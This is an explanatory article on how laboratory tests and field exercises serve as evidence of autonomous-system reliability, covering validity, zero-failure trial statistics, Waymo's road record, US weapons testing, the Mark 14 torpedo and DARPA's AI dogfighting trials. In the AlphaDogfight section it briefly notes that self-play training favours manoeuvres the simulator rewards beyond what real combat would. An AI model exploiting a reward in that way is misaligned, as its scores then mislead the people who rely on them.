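# Field Exercises and Laboratory Tests as Evidence of Autonomous System Reliability

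## What laboratory tests and field exercises are, and what each can show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one. Examples are a drone that finds its way to an address and a ship that steers itself through traffic. Developers, armed forces and regulators test such systems to estimate their reliability, the probability that a system does its task without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A laboratory test is any test under controlled conditions, in simulation or on a bench. A field exercise is a large event in which military units use a system outdoors in a realistic scenario, often against a live opposing force.

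Laboratory tests and field exercises often give conflicting results. Suppose an official must decide whether to buy a system that did well in simulation and badly outdoors. The outdoor result is sometimes more trustworthy because the conditions are closer to those of real use. But an outdoor failure can also come from a loose cable, an undertrained crew or unusually bad conditions that day, and the simulation result may be correct for a narrower question. To interpret either result, the official needs to know what each test held fixed.

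### The ladder of tests

Engineers usually test a system in a series of settings. At each step they replace something simulated with something real and give up some control over the conditions.

| Rung | What is real | What the testers control |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The decision software, or a version of it | Physics, sensors, weather and opponents; they can repeat a run exactly |
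| Hardware in the loop | The system's own computer, sometimes with its sensors or motors | The simulated world that feeds signals to that hardware |
| Bench test | Components such as an engine or a radio, on a stand or test rig | Load, temperature, inputs and running time |
| Instrumented range | The whole system, outdoors, in real air, water or terrain | Route, targets and timing; instruments record what happened |
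| Field exercise | The system, military crews, the weather, other units, often an opposing force | The scenario and the rules, and those only loosely |
| Use | Everything | Very little, sometimes not even what gets recorded |

These types of test overlap. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is part simulation and part bench test, and a single event can combine several types. Youngblood (1995), using military modellers' terms, separated live forces (actual equipment), virtual forces (people in simulators) and constructive forces (entities that exist only inside a computer). A real aircraft flying against a computer-generated opponent mixes live and constructive forces, so a report that calls the event only a "flight test" omits the fact that the opponent was simulated.

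Different kinds of test also expose different faults. A simulation can show that the software makes poor choices from good information, but it will not show salt getting into a connector unless the model includes salt. A bench test may find an overheating motor but miss an operator's misreading of the display.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour in the physical world. It arises because the model omits some things, such as sensor noise, worn parts and delays, and gets others wrong. Richard Kass, in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008), wrote that experimental capabilities rarely perform as well in the real environment as in simulation. His view deserves weight because he had spent some 25 years on US military field tests and experiments, but it is a rule of thumb unsupported by figures. The gap has no standard size,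 so officials cannot simply subtract it from a simulated score. Part of the difference between simulated and field results may also come from test conditions rather than the gap, as when the simulation assumed calm air and the exercise took place in a gale. To separate the two, testers need paired runs, in which they run the same scenario in simulation and in the field and compare the outcomes.

### What a test is for

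Tests of the same drone on the same range can serve different purposes. In developmental testing, the developer or programme office looks for faults and checks whether the system meets its specifications. Failures are useful because engineers can trace and fix them. But these fixes keep changing the system, so a success rate pooled over six months of developmental testing may not describe any version that is ever fielded.

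In operational testing, typical users try a system under realistic conditions to learn whether it is effective and dependable in use. The *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016) from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, sets out the legal requirement for major US programmes. Before production goes beyond a low initial rate, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must report to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the item is effective, suitable and survivable for combat. Operational and developmental testing can overlap, however. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* allows an operational assessment to draw on developmental results if the testers ran those tests with operational realism.

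An experiment varies something on purpose to see what changes. A demonstration is arranged to show that something can work, with little chance of finding that it does not. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* gives a more favorable, official American definition, describing demonstrations as evaluations of whether a prototype can do what it was developed to do and reserving experiments for testing hypotheses. Even under that definition, one successful run shows that success is possible but does not establish how often it will occur.

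Event names are a poor guide to which of these took place. According to the National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004), advanced concept technology demonstrations start from technology that already works and assess its military utility. That assessment can be negative. A tutorial from I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference, lists "demonstration experiments" as one type of experiment. A better guide is what outcome the organisers would have counted as failure, and whether they wrote that down beforehand.

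### Kinds of validity

Validity concerns the step from a result to a conclusion, so a test can be valid for one claim but not for another. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, give the standard definitions of internal and external validity. Internal validity is the sound demonstration that one thing caused another. External validity is how far that causal relationship holds beyond the circumstances of the study. Experimenters sometimes sacrifice external validity to achieve internal validity.

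Construct validity is whether the quantity measured stands for the thing claimed. Companies testing self-driving cars in California reported their disengagements, broadly the human interventions on the road. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a low count does not show that a car is safe. Each company picked its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so the count reflects the difficulty of the roads as well as the quality of the driving. The researchers add that a raw count means little without the number of miles driven, and that a rate measured in one set of conditions does not automatically transfer to another. These data came from public roads, near the top of the ladder, so a realistic setting does not guarantee construct validity.

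Ecological validity is the degree to which results from a test setting hold in the setting where the system will be used. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something much narrower. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object in the world, such as how well the size of an image on the retina predicts the size of the thing seen.

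Brunswik's idea of representative design, that researchers should sample situations as carefully as subjects, is the one that matters for testing machines. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) states the rule behind it, that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Brunswik complained that psychologists applied a double standard, recruiting many people but putting them all in the same situation. In Hammond's example, researchers studying how accurately people judge character might have 50 to several hundred participants all judge a single person, then report on judging people in general. Flying a thousand drones round one course makes the same mistake, because it samples many drones but only one situation.

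Brunswik reversed the habit in a study published in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed one student through her day, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The study covered 180 situations but only one subject. Dhami and colleagues say this justified generalising to the things she met in her daily life. It gave weaker grounds for generalising to other people.

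Brunswik also objected to the factorial design, in which an experimenter crosses every level of one variable with every level of another. Each combination then turns up equally often, and the natural links between conditions disappear. Simulation studies of autonomous systems are often built just this way. Take a made-up system that succeeds on 99% of tasks in calm air and 60% in gales. A test grid with equal numbers of each gives an average of about 80%. If gales blow on 2% of working days, the figure in use is about 98%. Neither number is wrong, but only the second reflects the operational profile, the mix of tasks, conditions and opponents a system will meet in use, with how often each occurs. (The grid is still the better way to discover that gales are a problem.)

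Critics told Brunswik that sampling situations was impossible, or at least difficult. Hammond thought technology was weakening that objection, because researchers could replay recordings of real cases, such as the radar pictures that weather forecasters had worked from. Sampling also requires a tester to name the variables that would change the result if ignored, which is hard but worth doing. Other experimenters answered that they wanted only to test a hypothesis under the conditions it needed, not to generalise. Hammond saw an impasse there. Buyers do need to generalise, because they will use the system outside the test.

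Most people now use "ecological validity" loosely, to mean that a test resembles real life. In AI evaluation, *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term this way, for how closely test examples and conditions resemble real use. But how closely a test resembles real use can differ from how well it predicts performance there. A wind tunnel, for example, predicts lift rather well even though it looks like nothing in the sky.

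Hammond argued that the "real world" is an absurd concept and that claims to reflect it are empty. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to specify the context they care about instead. They cite the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's example of a bare laboratory room, which is a good place to study how children behave in a strange situation but not how they behave at home. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects less to the term "ecological validity" changing its meaning, but it too warns that researchers use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. It recommends judging the setting, the stimuli and the responses separately. The parts of a "realistic" field exercise also need to be judged separately, because the exercise may have real mud, fatigue and radio networks but an opponent who has agreed not to jam the radios.

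### Four requirements for a good experiment

Defence researchers have turned these ideas into a checklist. In 2006 The Technical Cooperation Program, which joins the defence science organisations of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published the *Guide for Understanding and Implementing Defense Experimentation* (GUIDEx). Kass co-wrote the guide, which is nearly 400 pages long. The Australian Defence Force's *Background for the Basic and Advanced Analytic Wargaming Courses* reproduces the 14 principles that summarise it. *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation* (Bowden and Williams, 2013) describes GUIDEx as the standard for judging defence experiments.

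Kass illustrates the four requirements with a two-day exercise. A unit searches for targets with its current sensors on the first day and with new sensors on the second. The measure is the percentage of targets detected.

**The unit must be able to use the new capability.** Kass calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the capability was not ready. The hardware may fail, the operators may have had too little training, or the scenario may never call for the new sensor.

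**The experiment must be able to detect a change.** If detections vary a lot from hour to hour for reasons unrelated to the change being tested, the experiment can miss a real improvement. Steadier conditions and more trials make this less likely.

**It must isolate the reason for the change.** Operators may find more targets on day two because they practised on day one. Kass (2009) illustrates this problem in a set of slides, *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity*, with two equally good systems, each worth 1 point a day. Practice adds nothing to the crew's score on Monday, 1 point on Tuesday, 2 on Wednesday and 3 on Thursday, so the daily scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 whichever system is in use. If the crew uses the current system on Monday and Tuesday and the future one on Wednesday and Thursday, the future system wins 7 to 3. If the crew alternates systems daily, starting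 with the current one, the future system still wins 6 to 4. The order current, future, future, current gives the correct result, 5 to 5, because practice then adds 3 points to each system's total.

The results must relate to actual operations. To judge this, Kass asks whether the prototype resembles the eventual product, whether the players are typical rather than a "golden crew" trained far beyond the norm, whether the measures capture what matters, and whether the enemy adapts.

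Simulation is good for detecting a change and isolating its cause. An analyst can run the same battle hundreds of times, altering only one sensor's range, so any consistent difference in outcome comes from the sensor. But every run depends on the modeller's assumptions. Field events use real units and equipment in real conditions, so their results are much easier to relate to operations. Changes and their causes are harder to identify, though, because organisers seldom repeat a trial and the weather, crews and enemy all vary together. The first requirement, being able to use the system at all, is also hardest to meet in the field, because real sensors can fail to switch on, while simulated ones always work.

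No experiment can fully satisfy all four, because meeting one can make another harder to meet. For example, repeating a scenario makes the measurement more precise, but it also teaches the crew the scenario. Kass therefore recommends a campaign of different experiments, in which the strengths of some make up for the weaknesses of others. In *Improving the Analytic Contribution of Advanced Warfighting Experiments*, a RAND study of large US Army events, Lucas, Bankes and Vye (1998) also recommend tying each live, virtual or constructive experiment to the decision it is supposed to inform.

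Kass suggests simulating many scenarios first and then taking into the field the one where the new capability helped most, because a capability that fails under favourable conditions will most likely fail elsewhere too. This is sensible when field time is scarce, and a failure in such an exercise counts heavily against the system, provided the crew could actually use it. But a success shows only what happened in the most promising case, and an outsider who does not know how the organisers chose the scenario will overrate it.

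### A delivery drone, taken through all four

An invented example shows how the requirements work together. A company delivers parcels to gardens by drone. A delivery fails if the parcel lands more than two metres from its mark or if a person has to take over from, correct or repair the drone. In simulation, new obstacle-avoidance software cut the failure rate from 8% to 2%. The company then flies the old version 40 times on Monday and the new version 40 times on Tuesday. Each version fails twice, and the manager concludes that the improvement existed only in the simulator.

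The flight logs show that the drones met an obstacle on only nine of Tuesday's flights, because the route ran mostly over open fields. The loader had left the software in its old mode on four of those nine, so the new version could have made a difference on only five flights.

The trial was also poor at detecting an improvement. Even if the simulated failure rates held exactly outdoors, the new version would do no better than the old in about one such trial in six, so a tie is weak evidence that the new version is no better. A sample-size calculation would give the number of flights needed. The trial could not isolate the cause of a difference either, because Monday was still and Tuesday was gusty, and the crew had a day's practice by Tuesday. Wind would hide an improvement while practice would exaggerate it, and the company cannot separate the two effects afterwards.

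The exercise also differed from real operations. The engineers who wrote the software flew the drones themselves, in daylight in July, whereas most customers order on winter evenings and live in streets with washing lines and dogs. The two-metre rule may also be the wrong measure of success if customers care instead about whether the parcel arrives dry and unbroken.

The manager should still believe the simulation's finding that the new software picks better paths, but only around the obstacles the simulation's programmers modelled. The two days outdoors provide almost no evidence about the avoidance software, but they showed that staff get a loading step wrong, which nobody had modelled. For the next trial, the company could choose addresses and delivery times at random from its order book, as Brunswik would have wanted, give the drones to ordinary depot staff, and switch between the two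 software versions from one flight to the next.

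## Deciding what reliability to claim and how many trials it takes

Before the drone company can choose a number of flights for its next trial, the manager has to decide what claim the flights should test. A testable claim would be that between October and March, at random addresses from the order book and with ordinary depot staff in charge, at least 95% of deliveries put the parcel within two metres of its mark without human intervention. "The drone is reliable" is too vague for any result to contradict. The manager also has to decide how confident the company wants to be in the claim. The usual choice is 95%, which is unrelated to the 95% success rate.

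A reliability claim needs a measure that suits the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give several. Failures per hour suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and probability of failure on demand suits one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shut-down system. If the system has a natural mission, engineers can state the probability of completing it without failure. For a telephone exchange, they may care most about availability, the share of time it is working. The choice of measure can change which system looks better. For example, aircraft control systems are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per hour makes a long-haul aircraft look safer than a short-haul one with the same equipment, while a rate per flight avoids this problem.

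The claim should also state the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for converting a reliability figure from one environment to another.

The definition of failure needs the most care, because people can adjust it after a trial. For example, testers must decide whether a delivery has failed if the drone hovers for ten minutes until a dog goes indoors, or if a technician tightens a propeller just before launch. The US Navy faces the same question when it counts interventions on uncrewed ships. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence systems, recommends that the Pentagon set out its failure definitions and the expected conditions of use when it invites bids, before anyone has test results to defend.

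### Trials without a failure

Suppose that every flight in the trial succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. The tester then asks how low p could be while still giving the unbroken run a 5% chance. Setting p^n = 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 out of 20 flights succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 86%, so the tester can claim at most 86%. To support a claimed success rate of p with no failures, the tester needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(p) flights, rounded up. A claim of 95% needs 59 straight successes.

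| Claimed success rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

When the success rate is high, n trials without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

The 95% confidence means that a drone with a true success rate below 95% will pass a 59-flight test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a drone which has passed is good enough can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many of the drones tested are bad.

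Strict tests also reject good systems. The company estimated from simulation that the new software's failure rate was 2%, well within the claim. If that figure is right, the drone still has only a 30% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. Allowing one failure in 93 flights raises its chance of passing to 44%. One failure in 59 flights is therefore poor evidence that the drone falls short, and that result still supports a reliability claim of about 92%. To give a good drone a fairer chance of passing, the company has to pay for more flights.

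The company also has to set the test plan beforehand. If it plans 59 flights but would extend the test to 93 after one failure, a drone with a true rate of exactly 95% will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A claim about the whole mix of deliveries also doesn't carry over to each part of it. If rain falls on 5% of deliveries, a representative trial of 59 flights includes about three wet ones. Three successes out of three support a success rate of 37%. A company that cares about rain needs a separate claim for it, based on 59 flights in the rain.

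For a system that runs continuously, reliability evidence is measured in hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate and the mean time between them is m, the chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−T/m). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives m ≈ T/3, so 300 failure-free hours support a mean time between failures of 100 hours. A system with that mean has only a 37% chance of getting through any given 100 hours without a failure, and about a 90% chance of completing a 10-hour mission.

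The assumption of a constant failure rate may not hold when parts wear out. A hundred new drones flying three hours each also accumulate 300 hours, but that test would miss a bearing that wears out at hour 50.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who began in a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 95% chance of surviving another 53.

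### Why repeated trials in one place count for less

All these formulas assume independent trials, but field trials seldom are independent. Suppose a crewless ferry always succeeds in four harbours out of five and always fails in the rest, where reflections from the quay interfere with its radar, so its success rate across harbours is 80%. If the maker picks one harbour at random and runs 59 crossings there, the ferry has an 80% chance of completing them all. If the maker picks a new harbour at random for each crossing, the chance is about two in a million. The 59 crossings in one harbour sample only one situation, like the thousand drones flown round one course.

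Most cases are milder. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective number of trials when results come in groups, such as sites, crews or days:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all the same). With ρ at 0.2, sixty flights count as about 21 independent flights if they are spread over six sites, and as fewer than five if they are all at one site. The zero-failure formula then supports success rates of roughly 87% and 53%, respectively, compared with 95% for sixty independent flights.

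A tester cannot estimate ρ from a perfect score, because every group has the same result. The value has to come from earlier trials or engineering judgement. The practical course is to spread the trials over sites, crews and days from the start, even if that means running fewer trials.

Testing with a single crew causes the same problem as testing in a single harbour, since the crew's habits may happen to avoid whatever would have caused a failure. In the extreme case, a simulation rerun with identical inputs gives the same answer each time, so all the runs count as one trial. It is better to add varied simulated runs to the flights, but combining simulated and flight data needs its own method.

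### Very rare failures

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, and for some systems the claim is extreme. Littlewood and Strigini quote the usual requirement for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. That requirement is reasonable, since it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the T/3 rule, showing that an airliner meets it takes three billion hours without a failure.

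In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail on no more than one 10-hour mission in a billion. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

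Cheap computing has since eased this limit, though only for simulation. A million simulated copies would reach the same total in about 14 months, but the simulation would leave out any condition so rare that nobody has seen it yet.

Butler and Finelli also examined ways engineers hoped to get around the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement seen as each fault is found and fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the billion-to-one requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

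Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find and fix the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester needs a long failure-free run after the last fix before trusting the repaired version even as much as the old one.

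How much redundancy improves reliability depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and the system handles one input a second, it fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as one in a hundred each hour. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence allows. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens even when the teams never speak to each other because some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, the next probably will too.

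A development method's good track record is only limited evidence that its next system will succeed. If the method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes in five. They conclude that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the system meets that target before testing starts. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers would have to choose between two options they disliked, which were to accept less ambitious reliability requirements or to stop expecting experiments to show that systems meet the ambitious ones.

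### Driverless cars and 270 million miles

Road deaths are much more common than airliner catastrophes, but they raise the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), started from the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n shortcut, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that such cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

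That calculation assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% reduction in injuries takes only 161 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as fixed and known. The death rate has changed since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and many injuries go unreported. They conclude that developers cannot drive enough miles to prove safety before release, and suggest pilot studies as an intermediate step.

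One objection is that they ignored everything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, a co-author of a later study of the same problem argues that nobody would build such a car without precautions that give some confidence before the first mile. The useful question is then how much confidence the driving adds. This approach is more realistic, but strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence still depends heavily on the initial confidence.

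The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven the necessary miles by operating a service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance might move a count of 185 by about 15% in either direction, so it does not explain the gap.

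The comparison depends on a fair human baseline, and an outside study helps check it. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Drive's *Waymo's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers* treats the limits of the available data as the main lesson. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the average.

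The mileage has therefore more or less settled the question of injuries for the roads and conditions that make up most of the record, but not the question of deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, and Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

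The mileage was also weak evidence of how the cars would handle freeway roadworks. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

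Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so none of these events would count against it in an analysis of injury crashes. The regulator defined failure differently. It was also looking at a small part of the operational profile, since Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, less than eight months before the mileage count ends. Similar incidents in May 2026 had already led to a pause and corrective action, but the cars still entered construction zones afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem with fixes.

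Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that another reason for caution is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. He also noted that remote staff help cars in difficulty, so the record measures the cars and the staff together.

### How often US weapons miss their requirement

Few buyers will ever have 270 million miles of evidence, but they can ask how earlier systems fared at the same stage. The Pentagon has tracked this for decades, and the National Research Council collected the results of operational testing.

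| Systems or tests | Period | Share that missed the reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 170 systems overseen by the Pentagon's test office | From 1985 | 30% |
| Operational tests of the largest programmes | 1985–1990 | 59% |
| Operational tests of the largest programmes | 1996–2000 | 80% |
| The Army's largest programmes | 1997–2006 | About two-thirds |
| 52 systems in reports to Congress | 2006–2011 | 50% |
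| 15 systems in a separate review | Fiscal 2011 | 60% |

The figures cover different programmes, and some count tests while others count systems, so averaging them would be misleading. "Missed" can also mean that a system did not demonstrate that it met the requirement, which may be impossible in a short test even for a good system. Still, for an official who knows only that a major system has reached operational testing, roughly even odds that it will miss the requirement is a reasonable starting estimate. Missing the requirement has rarely stopped a purchase. All 52 systems in the reports to Congress entered full-rate production, although the test office had judged 30% of them unsuitable.

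Some of these failures were expected. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, wrote in its fiscal 2015 report that many programmes enter operational testing with significant problems that earlier tests had already found. Systems that did well in developmental testing presumably succeed in operational testing more than half the time, but there is no clean figure for them alone.

Good developmental results do mislead, though. The Army statistician Paul Ellner told a National Research Council workshop in 2011 that a substantial percentage of systems turn out much less reliable in operational testing than in developmental testing. The Council's explanation begins with how developmental testers work. They usually follow a script, so the operators know what is coming. The operators and maintainers are often not typical ones, and the enemy's countermeasures are often missing or incomplete. The two kinds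 of test may not even count the same things, because no rule obliges testers to use one definition of failure throughout. (Developmental tests can also be harsher than real use, when engineers overload parts deliberately to make them fail sooner.)

Other causes arose earlier. In 2008 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that programmes had largely stopped planned reliability growth work over the previous 15 years. The Council adds that acquisition reforms in the mid-1990s scrapped military standards and cut the staff who oversaw engineering and testing. Unreliable designs then reached testing late, when changes cost most. After seven years of F-22 production, the Air Force needed another $400 million, partly to bring the fighter up to its baseline reliability requirement.

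The Council wants developmental testers to use stresses closer to those of real use, which it expects would eliminate or greatly reduce the gap between developmental and operational test results. It also wants programmes to meet interim reliability targets before operational testing. The Pentagon had begun changing its guidance in 2008, but later reports from its test office, DOT&E, suggest slow progress. C4ISRNET's *Audit finds gaps in cybersecurity of critical DoD systems* (2015) quotes the office on a "poor track record" that persisted despite work on more than 90 systems. Michael Gilmore, the office's director, warned in his last report, for fiscal 2016, of a continuing trend of fielding equipment that troops could not count on in combat.

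### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy had learned the same lesson with worse consequences. Its submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, and captains soon reported torpedoes that ran straight at a ship and passed beneath it without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the weapon, tended to blame the crews.

Torpedoes were expensive, and the Navy wanted to recover them after peacetime practice, so crews fired them with water-filled heads. These weighed less than the explosive warhead, so the torpedo ran deeper in war than it had in practice. The depth sensor was also badly placed on the tapering tail, where water flowing past at speed lowered the pressure. The torpedo therefore behaved as if it were shallower than it was and steered down. The testers' depth recorder was in a similarly bad position and had the same error, so its readings matched the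 torpedo's, and even a thousand more practice runs would not have revealed the error.

The Navy had hardly tested the new magnetic exploder with live warheads. In 1926 it fired two shots at an old submarine, and one worked. With one success in two trials, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is at least about 2.5%.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, had his men hang a fishing net in the water near Albany and fire torpedoes through it. The holes gave a measure of depth independent of the torpedo's own sensor and the testers' recorder. The first torpedo, set to run at 10 feet, cut the net at 25 feet. Two more cut it at 8 and 11 feet below their set depths.

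Three shots were enough to refute the claim that the torpedo held its depth, because the errors were large and all in the same direction. Had the shots been accurate, they would have provided almost no evidence that the torpedo was reliable. The Bureau objected that Lockwood's crews had not balanced the torpedoes properly. Lockwood repeated the trial in July with much the same result, and in August the Bureau accepted that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep.

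Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, crews found that the magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all. When they switched it off and relied on the contact exploder, they found that the firing pin tended to jam when the torpedo hit squarely. The Navy did not have a dependable Mark 14 until the autumn of 1943.

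## AI dogfighting: from simulated wins to flights in a real F-16

Since 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been moving AI pilots from simulation into real fighter jets. It began with dogfights, in which two aircraft manoeuvre at close range to point their guns at each other. In 2020 the AI programs, or agents, beat expert pilots in simulation. In 2023 later agents flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over. The Air Force has kept the score of those fights secret, so outsiders cannot check how well the simulated wins predicted the results in flight. They can still compare the information and weapons the agents had in each setting, and the rules they fought under.

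### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to reduce the risk of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which was to end with flights in full-size aircraft. The agency chose eight teams, from small firms such as Heron Systems to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulated arena and the first opponents. The teams fought the laboratory's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, then one another in May, and met for a three-day online final in August (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022).

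The arena calculated each aircraft's motion with JSBSim, an open-source flight model. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up from the perspective of Lockheed's team. Fifty times per simulated second, an agent received exact values for its own position, speed, attitude and fuel, and for its opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining "health". It then sent back commands for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The agents could not lose track of an opponent behind a wing or in the glare of the sun, as a real pilot can.

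The gun fired no shells. An aircraft lost health whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone 2 degrees wide extending from the opponent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 and nothing at 3,000. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, described the weapon as essentially a laser beam. Shells from a real gun take most of a second to cover 3,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim at the place where the target will be. The simulated gun removed that problem, and near its maximum range it scored hits even with the nose pointing some 50 feet wide. Pope and colleagues call the simulator high-fidelity, which is fair for its aerodynamics but not for its gun or its perfect sensors.

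The leading agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. An untrained agent almost never gets its gun on target, so Lockheed's team added smaller rewards for progress towards doing so. The team also trained three specialised agents and a fourth that switched between them.

The Johns Hopkins laboratory trained its own best agent by self-play, in which each new version fought stored copies of earlier ones. Once a version won often enough, the system stored a copy of it and repeated the process. Self-play supplies any number of suitably skilled opponents without a human. But every fight follows the simulator's rules, so training will favour any manoeuvre that those rules reward more than real combat would.

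In the final, Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then faced a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. Their five fights began from neutral positions at different altitudes, and the agent won all five. Most ended with a quick kill at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight.

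### What a 5–0 win supports

By the zero-failure formula, five wins out of five support a win rate of at least 55% if the fights were independent. They may not have been, because they took place in quick succession against one pilot who was changing tactics. If the correlation between their results (ρ) was 0.2, the five fights count as fewer than three independent ones, and the lower bound falls to about 34%.

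Agents with the same perfect score can also differ in skill. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0, yet it lost heavily to Heron's. If the final consisted of 20 independent fights, Heron's 16 wins support a win rate of at least 60% against Lockheed's agent. Despite the four losses, that minimum is higher than the one supported by Heron's unbeaten run against Banger.

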